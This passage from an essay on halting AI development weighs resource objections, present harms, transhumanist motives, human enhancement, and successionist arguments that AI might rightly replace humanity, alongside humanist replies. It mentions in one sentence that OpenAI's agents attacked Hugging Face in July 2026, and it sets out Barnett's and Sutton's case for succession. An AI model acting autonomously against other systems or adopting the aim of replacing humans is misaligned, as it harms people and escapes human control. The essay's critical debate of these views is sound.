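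A government that wants AI companies to pay for human needs can tax them without halting AI development. A 5% levy on the four companies' planned investment would raise about $36 billion, and a halt might reduce that revenue by reducing the investment. Supporters of the race face a similar distribution problem. They expect automation to make the world enormously rich, but a person without savings or a job would share in those riches only if a government or a donor arranged it.

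The objection about resources is a reasonable argument for taxing AI companies and treating their workers better, but it is a weak one for or against a halt.

### Campaigners and the people harmed now

Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause cited in support. Three days after the letter, the four published a reply saying that it ignored harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media flooding the internet, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands (DAIR Institute, 2023). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The four also described the Future of Life Institute as broadly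 committed to a future of "radically enhanced posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people.

AI's present harms are well documented. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI filter its models' output. Some said the work had left them mentally scarred. Police have also arrested innocent people because face recognition misidentified them.

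Some people who warn about extinction have dismissed such cases. When asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once humanity is extinct the other issues "cease to even matter". This is true but a poor guide to what to do today, because if the chance of extinction is 10%, there is still a 90% chance that a wrongly arrested man will have to live with what happened to him.

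It is hard to say whether warnings about extinction take attention from present harms. News coverage is limited, but people who start to worry about one danger from AI may pay more attention to the others. Some remedies help with both. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to be accountable for what their products do. Inspectors enforcing a halt would need much of the same information, but they would keep it secret, so it would be less useful to an artist trying to find out whether a company had copied her work.

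A halt alone would do very little for the Kenyan workers or the wrongly arrested man, because existing systems would stay in use. Supporters who say a halt protects people from AI should acknowledge this, and present harms need separate laws.

Part of the critics' 2023 case, which called powerful digital minds imaginary and the risks hypothetical, is also out of date. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so danger from AI systems acting on their own is no longer hypothetical, though the attack is only weak evidence that AI could cause extinction. AlgorithmWatch had already adopted a middle position in 2025. It took long-term risks seriously but rejected the idea that AGI is the only thing worth discussing.

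### Who wants a halt, and why

Critics charge that campaigners want to delay AI so that they can reach a posthuman future safely, and this is fair to some of them. Yudkowsky was an Extropian, a member of the first organised transhumanist movement. Nick Bostrom, who is sympathetic to a short pause late in development, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The philosopher Toby Ord writes hopefully of "heights of flourishing" far above present life, and The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out that there is a limit to how far human minds and bodies can flourish. Promising endless flourishing therefore tends to mean promising something other than humans.

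Many other supporters of a halt do not want a posthuman future. Steve Bannon, who signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition, has campaigned against transhumanism for years. Bernie Sanders talks mostly about workers and the power of billionaires. Polls have found that most Americans want slower AI progress, and most probably do not hope to become digital people.

The American neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel, a humanist, was calling for a halt to AI before most of the present campaigns existed. His 2021 essay *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* proposes banning AI research as societies might ban the creation of human-animal hybrids. The title refers to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Hoel opposes a posthuman future, and he later argued that keeping humanity human should itself be a long-term goal.

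A halt also does not commit anyone to posthuman development. A transhumanist and a Catholic bishop could both support the same ten-year halt, since neither has to give up anything permanently. They would probably disagree about how to end it. The transhumanist would want to resume once researchers had made superintelligence safe, but the bishop might object to a safe successor to humanity as much as to a dangerous one. Requiring strong public support before ending the halt, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, would give people like the bishop a chance to keep it in place.

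### Using a halt to make people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares hope people might use a long halt to enhance human intelligence. They think alignment is too hard for present researchers, who keep expecting clever ideas to work that then fail. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they suggest that much smarter people might learn to expect an idea to work only when it will. Several biotechnology researchers have told them there are promising ways to start, and AI built specifically for biology might speed up the work. They call the plan "very uncertain" but think it deserves much more investment.

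The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests human enhancement as a use for the time a ban would buy, but the ban it proposes does not depend on enhancement. It says a ban could spare present chatbots, self-driving cars and well-supervised medical AI, much as the MIRI draft would. It also says that anyone worried about a ban holding civilisation back should speed it up elsewhere, for example by building nuclear power plants or by letting biochemists work on making people "healthier and stronger and smarter". Making people healthier and stronger is quite an ordinary aim, and a person can support the ban while rejecting the aim of making them smarter.

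The title of Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes the harshest version of the charge. The charge needs some care because "eugenics" can refer to very different things. Offering a treatment to adult researchers who want it would be nothing like what California did from 1909 to 1979, when it forcibly sterilised people it considered unfit.

Selecting or editing embryos for intelligence is closer to what the critics fear. The child could not consent to it, rich parents would probably get it first, and a government that sponsored it would be showing which kinds of children it preferred.

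Enhancing children's intelligence would also be slow. A child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to make discoveries in alignment before about 2050. At the historical rate of improvement in training methods, even a rule limiting unmonitored clusters to 16 chips would stop working after about eight years. So unless governments could greatly slow that improvement, a halt would probably fail before the children were old enough to help. Enhancing adults would be faster, but nobody has shown how to make healthy adults much more intelligent.

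The objection that enhancement takes up too many resources is weak, because the sums spent so far are small and some of the research might help people with dementia. The objection based on equality is considerably stronger.

### The case for artificial successors

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, so they reject the assumption that resources belong to humans. In September 2025 the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The event was invitation-only and meant for people interested in the idea, so the attendance doesn't show how common the view is inside those companies.

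Successionists defend their view in different ways. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further, and he mocks the wish to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), relies more on the claim that "succession to AI is inevitable". He argues that people should not resist it even though machines may "displace us from existence" (both quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). According to a second-hand account, Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for objecting to digital minds taking over. Page seems never to have defended the view in print.

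Matthew Barnett, who warned that a long halt might require a police state, has given the most careful version. He expects humans and AIs to live together peacefully and would consider it a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Joy, friendship and discovery matter because of what they are like for whoever has them, so it is arbitrary to count them for less in an artificial mind.
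2. Digital people could become far more numerous than humans and have richer lives.
3. Most of what is valuable in the future will therefore probably happen among digital people.
4. Treating the end of the human species as the end of everything valuable is a mistake, like a hunter-gatherer tribe treating its own end as the end of the world.

Barnett adds that the spread of farming destroyed entire hunter-gatherer cultures, often violently. He is glad that his ancestors accepted that loss in exchange for progress, and he is willing to risk the world he grew up in for the same reason.

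This is a serious argument, and calling it repugnant does not answer it. The second step is the most uncertain, because nobody knows whether an AI can have experiences. If none can, a world of only AIs would have no joy or friendship, however much the machines built, and Faggella's flame would have gone out. Successionists therefore have a good reason, by their own values, to want a halt until somebody can tell whether machines are conscious. The wait might be very long, but successionists usually think on a cosmic timescale, on which a few decades hardly matter.

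The hunter-gatherer comparison also supports less than it seems to, because someone alive today can be glad that farming spread without thinking farmers were entitled to kill the people in their way. Barnett is free to accept a risk to his own world, but he can't accept it on behalf of people who refuse it.

Sutton's argument is weaker. If succession were inevitable, resisting it would be pointless but harmless. The claim that people should not resist needs a separate argument that succession would be good.

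*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionism appeals to people who build AI and fear it because it lets them believe what they want to believe: that they are heroes, that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good. This may explain why the idea spreads in AI companies, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Campaigners against AI also like to think they are saving the world, and Gebru accuses both camps of this.

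### Speciesism and the humanist answers

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in his defence of animals, where he compared speciesism to racism. It would be fair to accuse someone of speciesism if they would torture a conscious AI for fun.

But giving human and digital lives equal weight does not justify replacing humans. If the two count equally, killing the eight billion people now alive would be as wrong as killing eight billion digital people. Killing a family of four to make room for ten happier strangers is wrong even when everyone involved is human. A consistent opponent of speciesism therefore has to reject any succession that involves killing people or taking away what they need to live. At most, the charge of speciesism applies to people who would object even to a gradual succession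 in which humans freely chose to have fewer children.

Vox's reporter offers a humanist reply that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. Bernard Williams defended a similar loyalty to humanity in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined well-meaning aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without humans. He thought it reasonable to ask anyone who agreed with the aliens whose side they were on.

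An obvious objection to the appeal to loyalty is that racists make it too, and digital people's lives would presumably be valuable to them. The best answer is probably that racists harm people who exist, whereas declining to create digital successors harms nobody, because they don't exist yet. Someone who thinks that every possible happy life ought to exist will disagree, but that belief would also oblige couples to have as many happy children as they could, which hardly anyone accepts.

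Other humanists appeal to human dignity. According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV rejects transhumanist and posthumanist aims in his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and describes AI as a data processor with no body, emotions or conscience. On this view, technology should heal people but not redesign them.

It is hard to say exactly where healing ends. A vaccine gives a healthy child resistance she would not otherwise have, and almost nobody thinks it makes her less human. Vox also points out that humans have always been changing, and that farming altered even the shape of their jaws. The dignity argument is most persuasive in extreme cases, such as replacing people altogether, and a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent those cases.

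Hoel's comparison with human-animal hybrids appeals to the feeling that some things should not be made, whatever the benefits. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on an estimate of the risk. It would still apply if researchers proved that superintelligence was safe, whereas Yudkowsky would lose most of his case for a ban.

Disgust is a weak basis for a permanent ban because such feelings change. Many people were once disgusted by the idea of conceiving a child in a laboratory, and surgeons have given patients kidneys from pigs with added human genes. People may get used to artificial minds as well, particularly if they grow up talking to them. A humanist who wants a permanent ban would have to persuade each new generation, and would probably do so better with arguments than with appeals to disgust.

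The humanist case is also harder to make once there are artificial minds that can suffer or enjoy their lives. They would have a claim to decent treatment that merely possible minds do not have. A ban on creating more would not wrong the existing ones, but switching them off might.
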